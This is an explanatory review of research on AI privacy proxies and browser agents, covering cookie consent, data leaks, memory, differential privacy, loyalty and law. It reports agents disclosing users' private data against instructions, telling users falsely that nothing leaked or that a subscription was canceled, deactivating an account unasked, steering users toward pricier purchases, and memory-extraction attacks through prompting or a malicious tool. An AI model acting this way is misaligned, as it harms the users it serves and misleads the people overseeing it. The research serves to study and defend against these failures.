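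Results also varied by model. When told to deny cookies, GPT-4o mini accepted them 46.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 1.8%. All six models are now old, and newer ones may follow the instruction more reliably. But the banner's design would remain a concern for anyone who gives no instruction, since changing the design alone moved acceptance from 25% to 100%.

An agent trying to protect its user may still fail to operate the controls. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 explicit privacy and security tasks on 28 live websites, such as turning off marketing cookies. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 82.5% of them without directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed half of the tasks involving toggle switches. Agents also tended to act even when a setting was already correct, and clicking a toggle in that case can switch a protection off. In one test, Gemini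 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when told only to sign out.

### An audit of eight browser agents

Commercial products have had similar problems. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, ran 15 tests on eight browser agents, which are products that let a language model operate a web browser. They found 30 vulnerabilities, at least two in every product.

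That total of 30 combines very different things. Seven are just cases of a product sending web pages to a model on a company's servers. Six are failures to warn about known phishing or malware sites. Eleven concern the decisions a privacy proxy makes, five about responses to banners and permission prompts and six about personal information.

To test for leaks of personal information, the researchers invented a user called Sarah and gave the agents her details, for example in an earlier chat message. They asked the agents to find the lowest price of shoes on a mock shopping site. One page showed the price but offered a discount in return for personal information, and another hid the price until the visitor supplied that information.

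Claude Computer Use and Director, a product from Browserbase, gave the site Sarah's email address, zip code, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was already visible. Director also sent her credit card number. Claude for Chrome gave only her age and zip code, and only when the page hid the price. ChatGPT Agent once worked out a zip code from its IP address and submitted it. Agents that didn't disclose Sarah's data mostly entered placeholders such as "test@example.com" or reported that they couldn't get the price. A placeholder protects the user's data but gives the shop false information in the user's name, which not every user would want.

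Hiding content also affected how agents handled cookies. Four of the eight products accepted all cookies in at least one test. Claude Computer Use and ChatGPT Agent did so only when the page required an answer before showing the price. One version of Browser Use accepted cookies everywhere because it came with an extension that accepts them automatically. Perplexity's Comet blocked cookie banners, and Claude for Chrome rejected cookies when the page required an answer.

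These results are about a year old, and companies have fixed some of the problems. Perplexity added the missing phishing warnings, and Director's developers updated its browser, which had been 16 major versions out of date. But Director's developers dismissed the report that it leaked personal information, and Anthropic asked for more details about the leaks from its two products.

### What clicks reveal on live shopping sites

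A proxy that checks only what an agent types will miss some disclosures. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay websites. Each agent received a shopping request mixed with background about an invented user. In one case, a woman with diabetes wants cheap glucose test strips, and the background mentions that she is divorced. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search bar or by clicking on a product or filter meant for divorced people.

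The main finding is that agents overshare five times as much through actions as through typing, but that ratio comes from one combination of model, software and website.

| Website and agent software | Disclosures through clicks and other actions | Disclosures through typing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Browser Use | 905 | 182 |
| Amazon, AutoGen | 223 | 4 |
| eBay, Browser Use | 28 | 58 |
| eBay, AutoGen | 342 | 46 |

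*Explicit disclosures by agents using GPT-4o.*

With Browser Use on eBay, typing revealed more than actions. But actions revealed more in 11 of the 12 combinations with three OpenAI models, so the general claim still holds up well. The ratio between the two varied too much to summarize in a single figure.

The counts are also weak evidence of harm. In the test-strip case, the researchers label the user's stated preference for Bluetooth irrelevant to the task. An agent that clicks on Bluetooth strips overshares by their definition, although the user might be pleased. In a comparison of search queries, the models usually left out irrelevant health information but included lifestyle preferences. The study provides stronger evidence that clicks can disclose information than that most of those clicks would upset anyone.

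Roh and colleagues also tested a prompt telling the agent not to use irrelevant information. With 13 invented users, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suggest that the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details. Goel and Gurevych's privacy prompts had the opposite effect on newer models. Roh and colleagues' result is weak evidence against privacy prompts in general, because the test was small and their prompt was vaguer than Goel and Gurevych's.

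Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started raised task success by up to 17.9 points, possibly in part because it made the requests simpler. For example, if a user mentions a taste for premium brands and then asks for the cheapest test strips, the agent has to decide which preference to follow.

The researchers also tried ten shopping prompts on commercial agents. Brave's agent and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas disclosed no irrelevant information, while Perplexity's Comet pasted long passages of the user's text into search boxes. In a separate search for a therapist, Comet entered an entire forwarded email, including the sender's history of abuse. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* dates these tests to September 2025. Brave competes with Perplexity and employs two researchers who worked on both SPILLage and the browser-agent audit, so an independent test of current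 versions would be more convincing.

### What the choice of a page reveals

An agent can disclose a private fact by choosing between ordinary links, without typing anything. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of websites. In one example, the user asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union and then register them for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organizations, including the union, or independently. Every option works, but choosing the union reveals to the event's organizers that the user belongs to it.

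Every user in the study had told the agent not to reveal their other accounts or personal details to any website. Agents that had read about the union membership still registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions. Across 20 kinds of private fact and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, agents chose the option that matched the fact in 61.1% of sessions. They chose the general option in 31.2%, compared with 87.2% for agents that hadn't visited the first website.

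The researchers shuffled the order of the options and varied which fact was true, which ruled out the simplest alternative explanations, such as an agent always preferring the first link or the same organization. Agents chose a given option in only 1.2% of the sessions in which a different one matched the user. The reported shares imply that a website guessing the private fact from an agent's specific choice would have been right at least 89% of the time.

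The user had explicitly put privacy first, and the general collection was enough to complete the task. The agents may still have been trying to help, since someone who asks for relevant resources might be better served by a collection for their own profession. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent noted before reaching the second website that it must not share the fact, yet it revealed the fact in 56.7% of those sessions.

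Agents protected some facts much better than others. The leakage score is how often an agent picked the option matching a fact about the user, minus how often it would have picked that option without knowing the fact. The score averaged 83 points for personal attributes such as occupation, account settings, and links to particular items such as a document the user owns. It was below 3 for the identity of the user's bank or health provider. Importing records from a named health provider is an obvious disclosure, whereas opening a guide for subscribers to the "Plus" plan looks like ordinary browsing.

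Agents were also more likely to reveal a fact they had used in the first task. The leakage score averaged 70.7 when that task required the fact and 32.0 when it didn't. The agents' notes help explain the difference. Agents wrote the fact down in 93.3% of sessions when they needed it and 25.5% when they didn't. Once they had written it down, they revealed it more than 80% of the time, whether or not the first task had required it.

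The websites were simple and artificial, and the software kept the agent's full history as it moved between them. Agents that carry over less information might leak less. Real websites might make the general option harder to find or less useful, which would probably increase leakage.

### When the agent says nothing leaked

In 34.5% of the sessions in which an agent revealed the fact, it told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal or account information. All six models did this. In one case, Claude opened a guide for "Premium" subscribers and then said it had used the plan's name "only... internally" to find the right guide, but the website's log showed which guide it had opened.

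That explanation suggests the model failed to recognize a click as a disclosure and did not deliberately hide the leak, but the effect on the user is the same. A user who checks on the agent by reading its messages may even be worse informed than one who ignores them.

Liu found another kind of false report when agents tried to cancel subscriptions. The platform obstructed them with discounts, offers to pause and an exit survey. In 184 of the 440 obstructed episodes that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that it had canceled. A user who believed this would keep paying for the service. More than half of these false reports came from the smallest model, but gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B also made some.

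A separate program could catch a false claim of cancellation by checking the account's status. False privacy assurances are harder to catch. Shahriar and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's assurances with its actions, but a log records only that the agent opened a page, so a person or another model still has to recognize what information that disclosed to the website.

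## The proxy's own memory as a privacy risk

A privacy proxy has to store much of the data it protects. It needs details such as a phone number or a diagnosis to fill in forms. It needs the user's preferences, and a rule like "never mention the fertility clinic to my employer" reveals the clinic. It also needs a history of past decisions, and the refusals in it show which subjects the user finds sensitive. Anyone who obtains the proxy's memory therefore gets the user's data and learns which parts the user most wants to hide.

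Ordinary assistants already build up similar records. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and describes them as a portrait that the system assembles, through an opaque process, from what people disclose in private conversations. Outsiders can sometimes get at such records. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes two attacks. MEXTRA extracts stored interactions just by prompting an agent. In SPORE, a malicious tool gets the agent to include stored secrets in the data it sends.

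A memory can also become more revealing without any attack, because an agent that consults it changes what the user says next.

### Eighty sessions with and without memory

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes of a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, including age, occupation, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who brought everyday requests to a support agent over 80 sessions. Four models played the agent in separate runs.

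After each session, the agent's model wrote a short summary and added it to the user's record. In half of the runs, the agent could read the earlier summaries while it talked to the user. In the other half it couldn't, but the record grew in the same way. Every five sessions, the model read the whole record and tried to infer all 24 attributes. The researchers define "leakage" as the share it got right, giving less weight to overlapping attributes such as personal and household income.

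| Agent's model | Leakage with memory | Leakage without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |

*After 80 sessions, with no restrictions on what users said.*

Memory added six points on average, and about eight when the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same records. Even without memory, the models got more than half of the attributes right, partly because the most common value is often a safe guess. Most of the leakage therefore comes from keeping any record of the conversations. But the effect of memory generally grew over time, and 80 sessions is a short history for an assistant that someone uses every day.

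### How a hint becomes a recorded fact

In one simulated run, a user mentioned changing shifts, and this went into the agent's summary. In a later session, the agent gave advice that assumed the user worked shifts. The user confirmed this and added a new detail, which went into the next summary. Kaneko and colleagues call this a loop, since each recorded detail gives the agent something to bring up again.

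The loop doesn't need the user to confirm anything. Users confirmed 28% of the values that the agent stated or presupposed and corrected 5%, but they let 66% pass. Some of these values then appeared in the summaries, despite instructions to record only what the user had said.

The timing of the disclosures shows that the agent's responses caused the difference. In the first session, when the memory was empty, users disclosed an exact value in about 14% of messages in runs both with and without memory. The rates were also nearly equal for the opening messages of later sessions, at about 21%. After the agent had responded, the rate fell slightly to 18.5% with memory, but dropped to 12.1% without it. Most of the additional disclosures turned an earlier hint into an exact value.

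To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued the runs with memory for ten more sessions from session 40. For a random group of each user's attributes, they removed everything in the agent's responses that stated a value, presupposed one or asked the user to confirm one. Users then disclosed 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 that the researchers left alone. This reduction of 21 per 1,000 is larger than the 9 or so expected if each edit had affected only the user's next message, so one mention evidently makes later mentions more likely.

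### Why correcting or refusing doesn't help

When users correct an agent's mistake about them, they give it accurate information that they may have wanted to keep private. For example, if the agent assumes that a divorced user is married, replying "I'm divorced" adds the divorce to the agent's record. If an attribute has only two possible values, such as whether someone has health insurance, just saying "that's wrong" reveals the correct one.

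The user can instead leave the error in place. In some runs, the simulated users were told not to state or confirm any attribute, and a filter rejected messages that did. These users corrected only 3% of the wrong values that the agent carried over from earlier sessions, compared with 31% for unrestricted users. About 68% of the wrong values went back into the record, and the model inferred 52% of them again at the next check. Such errors appeared in only about 4% of responses, but the users had no private way to remove them.

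Declining to discuss the subject was no better. Kaneko and colleagues chose five sensitive answers in advance and compared users for whom each answer was true with all other users.

| Sensitive answer | Refusal rate if true | Refusal rate if not | Correct guesses if true | Correct guesses if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21% | 7% | 27% → 41% | 90% → 71% |
| Not a citizen | 24% | 5% | 23% → 39% | 94% → 80% |
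| Has a disability | 18% | 6% | 29% → 38% | 86% → 74% |
| Unemployed | 15% | 6% | 24% → 31% | 91% → 83% |
| Very low income | 12% | 5% | 33% → 37% | 75% → 68% |

*The last two columns compare the model's next guess without a refusal and after one.*

After a refusal, the model was right about uninsured users 14 points more often and about insured users 19 points less often. Adding the two gives a shift of 33 points toward the sensitive answer, and the same sum for citizenship is 30. Neither group's accuracy changed by 30 points on its own. The model could also answer "undetermined", which counted as wrong, so part of the drop in accuracy for insured users may reflect uncertainty rather than guesses that they were uninsured.

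The model's inference was rational. Uninsured users refused three times as often as insured ones, so a refusal should triple the odds that someone is uninsured. If 10% of users have no insurance, the chance rises to 25% for a user who refuses. Three quarters of the people who refuse would still be insured, so a refusal can reveal that one person is uninsured and wrongly suggest the same about another.

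These results show only associations, because the model playing the users decided when to refuse. But the arithmetic applies to any proxy that stores refusals or makes them visible to a third party. A proxy could remove the signal by declining insurance questions whatever the true answer is. A user's choice of this rule might itself be a clue, so the rule would work best as a default for everyone.

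### What the eight-person pilot adds

Simulated users may be more or less talkative than real ones. When the researchers used Mistral Small 4 instead of Claude to play the users, memory added 11 points for one agent model and 8 for the other, so the effect doesn't depend on one simulator. They also ran a pilot with eight people, who each brought 30 real requests to an agent. They switched the agent's access to its memory on or off every five sessions and told participants not to state any of eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and marital status.

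By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. Across all participants, it first inferred an attribute correctly 31 times in sessions with memory and 7 times in sessions without. For seven people, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating. As in the simulations, participants let most of the agent's assumptions pass (80%).

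The pilot supports the claim that memory draws out more information, although eight people are too few to show how much more. It provides no evidence about the refusal results because its attributes didn't include insurance or citizenship. The researchers also couldn't check whether errors became entrenched, because they didn't record the true values of participants' attributes.

### Changing what the agent says

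Kaneko and colleagues then tried to weaken the loop at different points, using the two open-weight models. Another model rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with earlier sessions.

| Approach | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no protection | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Reject user messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
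| Reject user messages that even hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Anonymize user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymize summaries before storing them | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tell the agent not to state or presuppose attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The last approach is a short addition to the agent's prompt. It lets the agent use what the user asked for or preferred in the past, but forbids it to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user brings it up. This removed the leakage that memory had added and kept most of the quality improvement. It couldn't prevent the other 53%, which comes from what users volunteer.

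Anonymizing the summaries reduced leakage slightly more but lowered coherence by a full point. Part of that loss comes from how coherence is measured, since the measure gives higher scores to agents that carry forward what the user said earlier. A proxy that mostly answers data requests needs less conversational continuity than a support agent, so anonymization may suit it better than the scores indicate.

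A proxy could also follow the successful instruction when it escalates to the user. It could ask "The clinic wants to know about your insurance. May I answer?" instead of "Should I tell the clinic that you have no insurance?", which states a value for the user to confirm. Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording reduces leakage from a proxy, but it would be easy to adopt.

### Running the proxy on the user's device

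Even a careful agent leaves a revealing record, so it matters where that record is kept. Lin and colleagues reviewed 180 sources available by November 10, 2026, and found that the direct evidence on protecting an agent's long-term memory comes from controlled tests, none of it from agents in everyday use.

The simplest protection is to keep the memory on the user's own device, whereas some browser agents send whole pages to a company's servers. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) presents HomeLLaMA, a smart-home assistant that stores its memory locally. A small local model carries out commands and keeps updating a profile of the user. If the user is unhappy with a response and gives approval, the system can send a disguised version of the request to a larger remote model.

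Lin and colleagues report that ten people tried HomeLLaMA for 25 days in a laboratory and rated how well it adapted to them. It is one of the few designs tested with real people over time. The ratings didn't measure privacy. The privacy benefit follows from the design, since remote companies never receive the user's profile. A separate experiment measured what an attacker could infer from the requests that HomeLLaMA did send out.

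Even with local storage, someone with access to the device can read the memory, and third parties still see every disclosure and refusal. The loop would run just as well on a phone. Small models may also make worse decisions, although rules like ARIEL's can make up some of the difference.

For memory that has to be in the cloud, MemPrivacy replaces sensitive details with labeled placeholders before uploading it and keeps the key on the device. Someone reading the uploaded memory might still infer a fact from which placeholders appear together. Another system, Opal, processes memories inside protected hardware so that the company running the server can't see their contents or which ones the agent uses. Neither system controls what the agent later tells a third party.

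### Keeping less

A proxy could also delete old data and decisions. ARIEL stayed nearly as accurate with a much shorter history, so deletion might not make a proxy's predictions much worse, but the user would have to answer some extra questions.

The evidence that forgetting would improve privacy is weaker. Lin and colleagues describe simulations that compared different rules for forgetting and showed no significant difference in privacy scores. Kaneko and colleagues tested Mem0, a memory system that overwrites and deletes outdated facts, and found that memory still raised leakage by 10 points. The increase was only 3 to 6 points when the agent kept everything but read just the five most relevant summaries at each turn. Limiting what the agent reads may do more to weaken the loop than cleaning up what it stores, but it doesn't help if somebody steals the whole record.

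Deletion can also miss copies. An agent that reads "the user has diabetes" may write a summary, a meal plan and a new preference based on it. In a test called AfterDeleteBench, which Lin and colleagues discuss, deleting only the original entry left the fact recoverable in 73.5% of cases. When the researchers used a complete record of what the agent had derived from the entry to remove or rebuild all of it, they recovered nothing.

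Real systems may not keep such a record, and thorough deletion can destroy useful memories. Lin and colleagues ran a small experiment with 24 artificial memories. After they deleted everything connected to the target fact, no trace of it remained, but all the unrelated facts they checked were gone too. Deleting only the source preserved the unrelated facts in 16 of the 24 cases. Deletion also cannot retrieve what the proxy has already sent to a third party.

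### Adding noise to what leaves the device

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn by adding randomness to what a system releases. Suppose *u* and *u′* are two versions of a user's profile that differ only in the protected facts. A release method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*u*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*u′*) ∈ *S*]

Seeing the output can then multiply an observer's odds that a protected fact is true by at most exp(*ε*). If *ε* is 0, the output reveals nothing about the fact. If *ε* is 2, the limit is about 7.4, so an observer who thought the fact was 10% likely could come to think it is up to 45% likely.

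*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the profile that an assistant sends to a remote model with a request. In the paper's example, a user shares their occupation, cultural project manager, but withholds their work history. Deleting the work history isn't enough, because the occupation hints at it. The paper's main method replaces both with broad categories chosen partly at random, so the occupation becomes "Managers" and some internships in cultural projects become "Clerical support workers".

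On 500 profiles, the method kept 89% of the facts that users had agreed to share and revealed at most 35% of those they withheld. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts when they revealed no more of the withheld ones. But Li and colleagues tested values of *ε* from 2 to 8,192. At 64, the value in the example above, the odds can change by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷, so the formal guarantee is worthless and any protection comes from the vagueness of the categories.

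A proxy could use this method only for some requests. A chatbot can improve a cover letter without knowing the user's exact job, but a restaurant needs the user's real phone number to call them. The method also treats the user's choice to share or withhold each fact as public, so it doesn't hide refusals. Each new release of the same facts adds to the total *ε*, but reusing an earlier release does not.

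Repeated answers can reveal a fact that no single answer states. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a meal-planning app that can't ask whether the user has diabetes but keeps getting suggestions suited to someone who does. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, June 2026), a survey, lists inference across sessions as one of the two least-protected risks. Of the controls it compares, only information-flow control covers both risks. This control labels each piece of data and restricts where anything derived from it can go.

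DP-MemView, published two months later, uses noise instead. It picks a general style of answer, such as "blood-sugar-conscious", partly at random, and the model that writes the answer receives only that style. Each selection uses up some of a fixed privacy budget. When the budget for a trait runs out, the app gets generic advice.

Kim and colleagues tested this on pairs of artificial memories that differed only in a protected trait. They used a classifier to predict, from the agent's answers to 16 questions, which memory it had used.

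| What the agent used | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Generic advice only | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Relevant memories in full | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| The same memories, with answers filtered afterwards | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Only memories chosen for the task | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Memories with placeholders | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DP-MemView | 0.54 | 0.51 |

*Results for Llama 3.1 8B on the synthetic memories.*

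Giving the agent only the memories chosen for the task didn't help, since a meal planner has a good reason to use a diabetes diagnosis. DP-MemView hid the trait almost completely while keeping most of the personalization, but its privacy budget in this test allowed at most three personalized selections per trait. A daily user would soon get only generic advice, unless the designer used less of the budget on each selection and accepted less accurate selections. The privacy guarantee also fails if the designer overlooks a memory that implies the trait.

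Noise is least useful when a fact rules out some actions entirely. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user for whom evening appointments are unsuitable. A booking service that never receives an evening request from this user may eventually infer the restriction. To hide it, the agent would have to make nearly the same requests for users who are free in the evenings, so it could almost never book evening appointments for them either.

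## Whose interests the proxy serves, and what the law can add

A proxy can predict its user's choices almost perfectly and still serve its provider or a third party. Accuracy measures how often the proxy makes the decision its user would make, which is different from loyalty, or whether it uses what it knows for the user's benefit. Accuracy can even help a disloyal proxy, because a company that knows exactly which disclosures a user will tolerate can ask for all of them.

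The tests described so far compare a proxy's decisions with people's judgments or count leaks to outsiders. An agent could pass most of them and still misuse the information it has about the user.

### Agents that spend more for richer users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents shop differently for rich and poor users. Its 32 invented users covered every combination of five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each user asked for help choosing a flight between Denver and Chicago, a health insurance plan or a computer science PhD program. The basic request gave no hint of income ("I have a meeting in Chicago"). The agent could look up the user's attributes or read their inbox, and then recommended five items from a fixed list of 200. The study tested thirteen models in about 325,000 runs.

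Prices were the same for everyone, so an agent could change what users paid only by steering them. The researchers measure this as

Δ = E[*p* | wealthy user] − E[*p* | poor user]

where *p* is the average price of the recommended items.

| Model | Gap for flights | Gap for insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
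| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

*Six of the 13 models, with access to all five attributes.*

Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that a gap like this isn't necessarily disloyal, since wealthy travelers may prefer a better seat. But compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, informed agents recommended insurance that cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and only $14 less for poor ones.

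The evidence is clearer for users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The cheapest fare was $91. A perfect list of five flights would average more than that, but it would be the same for everyone. This $208 gap is the study's most striking result, and it comes from one fairly old model. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Opus mostly stopped steering once the user stated a goal. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides cost. Setting a maximum price in dollars almost eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

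Hiding data from the agent reduced the gaps only if it was the right data. Blocking the financial attribute reduced the flight gaps to about $20 or less. Blocking employment raised Opus's insurance gap from $284 to $317, presumably because the model relied more on the financial information it still had. (The paper's headline increase of 40%, for GPT-5.5, is less certain because the paper gives two values for that gap.) Limiting how much email the agent could read didn't reliably help either. Opus's flight gap was $59 when it could read the whole inbox and $248 when it could open only two emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and it nearly always chose the two emails about money.

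The study shows that an agent can infer something true about its user and then act on it against the user's instructions. It isn't evidence that companies bias their agents, because no provider stood to gain from the recommendations. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that models may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford. The results also suggest that deliberate steering would be hard to notice, because each recommendation looks like ordinary personalization. The researchers compare the agents' behavior to surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. The US Federal Trade Commission published findings on that practice in January 2025.

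### Training an agent to protect its user

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried to train loyalty directly. They define it as controlling information in both directions. A loyal agent keeps the other side from learning things it could exploit, and bases its own decisions on evidence the user has authorized, whatever the other side claims. An agent negotiating a lease needs to do both, but in one such negotiation GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget.

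The researchers built a benchmark of 10,298 synthetic examples, covering situations such as bargaining, complaints and financial advice. For the examples about leaks, a second model plays the opponent. It doesn't see the user's private information, but reads the agent's reply and writes down whatever it can infer. A judge then compares those inferences with a list of the user's secrets and calculates the leakage:

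*L* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the severity of secret *i*, from 1 to 3, and *sᵢ* is how much of it the opponent recovered, from 0 to 1. The reward is *U* − 0.5*L*, where *U* measures progress on the user's task. This method catches secrets that the agent reveals indirectly. When the researchers removed the opponent and scored replies directly against the list, the trained model leaked 22.6 points more.

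| Model | Leakage | Task utility | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 57.7% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 19.0% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.0% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 5.6% | 62.8% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 65.0% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 65.8% | 87.9% |

The trained Llama leaked less than Claude Opus 4.8, but it still chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the cases with manipulated evidence. Both trained models in the table kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage against an opponent they hadn't trained with. They didn't seem to protect secrets by lying. In samples of 500 replies per model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

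A privacy proxy would need a stricter reward than this one. A reply that completes the task but leaks half of the secrets, weighted by severity, scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while one that makes slightly less progress and leaks nothing scores 0.67. *PrivAct* gives a negative reward to any leak. The test also measures one reply at a time, to an opponent with no other information about the user, whereas a real platform may already have years of data.

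A larger limitation is that the opponent is always an outsider, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would protect its user from the company that runs it. That company also chooses the opponent and the reward, so it could use similar methods to train an agent that reveals more about its user.

### Who will supply the proxies?

Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, worry that companies that want people's data will end up controlling the agents that are supposed to guard it. Their article responds to two legal scholars, Kar and Yu, who want courts to stop enforcing most online privacy terms. Companies would then have to present their requests briefly and clearly. Pasquale and Carter expect the following to happen next:

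1. People still won't read the terms, and will delegate the decision to AI agents.
2. Companies that depend on data will build lenient agents and promote them heavily.
3. The lenient agents will crowd out the strict ones.
4. Commercial interests will then decide which uses of data are acceptable, which should be a matter of public policy.

The prediction about delegation is the best supported. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies now, and hiring a lawyer for such small transactions makes no sense. People may not seek out a privacy agent, but the general-purpose agents they use for errands already make privacy decisions for them.

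The prediction about lenient agents is more speculative. Pasquale and Carter point to search engines, which at first clearly separated paid results from ordinary ones and later blurred the difference. App stores could similarly rank strict agents lower. A lenient agent could play down the risks of a privacy term, or collect data itself on the pretext of explaining it. They give no example of a company doing this with a privacy agent, but AI companies do have a motive, because they have begun to sell advertising. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertisers can install an OpenAI script that sends page views and purchases to OpenAI. OpenAI says that advertisers don't receive users' conversations or memories.

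Competition could encourage companies to protect users' privacy if somebody tested their agents and published the results. Users can switch if an agent gives away too much, and a company with a stricter agent can advertise the fact. But people often miss what an agent discloses, whereas they notice qualities such as speed. The method of *Et Tu, Brute?* would suit these tests well. A tester could give an agent the same request from different users, or change whether its provider profits from the answer, and compare the responses.

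Nonprofits could also supply agents. Pasquale and Carter's strongest example is Consumer Reports, which relies on subscriptions and foundation support. They also suggest that governments could build or subsidize agents, as the US Digital Service did with free tax-filing software. Besides funding, an outside agent needs access to the services it deals with. Companies have threatened legal action against independent tools, including one that helped Facebook users unfollow everything in their feeds. Pasquale and Carter would require companies to let customers delegate access, and would forbid them to cut off existing customers who refuse new terms. A public-interest agent that ran on a commercial model might still have that model's tendencies.

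Governments could also license agents or make them fiduciaries, with a legal duty to put the user's interests first. The European Law Institute has proposed requiring agents to disclose conflicts of interest, but this seems weaker because people would have to read the disclosures.

Another reply is that companies already write the terms that people accept without reading, so even a fairly lenient agent might improve matters by rejecting some of them. Pasquale and Carter partly agree, calling agents a second-best solution worth trying. But a lenient agent could also make things worse. Kar and Yu object to today's terms on the grounds that nobody really agreed to them. If a user's own agent has read and accepted the terms, a company could argue that the user did agree.

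### When sensible bargains add up badly

Even a perfectly loyal proxy wouldn't solve the second problem that Pasquale and Carter describe. A bank offers customers a small one-time discount if its app may track everything they do in other apps. A customer who doesn't mind being tracked might reasonably accept, and an accurate and loyal proxy would accept for them. Once enough customers have accepted, the bank can learn a great deal about their lives, and may earn far more from that information than the discounts cost.

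One person's data is worth very little until it is combined with many other people's. Each customer bargains separately, so if one refuses, the bank loses almost nothing and has no reason to offer more.

Pasquale and Carter suggest requiring companies to pay people 66% of the value of their data, either in advance or as royalties. If the bank expected to earn $30 from each customer's data, it would owe each customer about $20 instead of, say, a $5 discount. They offer the percentage only as a starting point, and expect companies to hire experts to argue that the data is worth less. The proposal would divide the profits more fairly, but it wouldn't reduce the tracking, and larger payments might even persuade more people to accept it.

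The tracking can also affect people who refuse it. If nearly everyone accepts the discount, refusing becomes unusual, and the bank may draw conclusions from a refusal, much as the model in the memory experiment did when users declined to discuss their insurance. A proxy that weighs only its own user's gains and losses would ignore this effect on others.

A proxy with millions of users might be able to bargain for all of them. Pasquale and Carter doubt that platforms would negotiate with an individual, but a platform might negotiate if it risked losing millions of customers' data at once. The proxy's operator would then hold a great deal of power, and users would need some assurance that it wouldn't sell their cooperation to the bank.

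### Is an agent's consent valid?

American contract law accepts agreements made by software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes these contracts, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Pasquale and Carter note that these laws may hold users to a proxy's mistake. A user could try to recover the loss from the developer, but the law on developers' liability is still developing.

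Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Someone who tells a proxy to accept analytics cookies on news sites has at least expressed a wish about that purpose. It is harder to argue that someone gave specific and informed consent when a proxy inferred it from 60 of their past decisions about other companies.

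Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addressed automated consent in its February 2026 guide to agentic AI, which is for organizations that deploy agents, not for people who use a proxy at home. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake or because of an attack, and says organizations shouldn't allow automated consent "without some kind of control". That seems to rule out an agent that consents without restriction, but not one that stays within limits the user has set.

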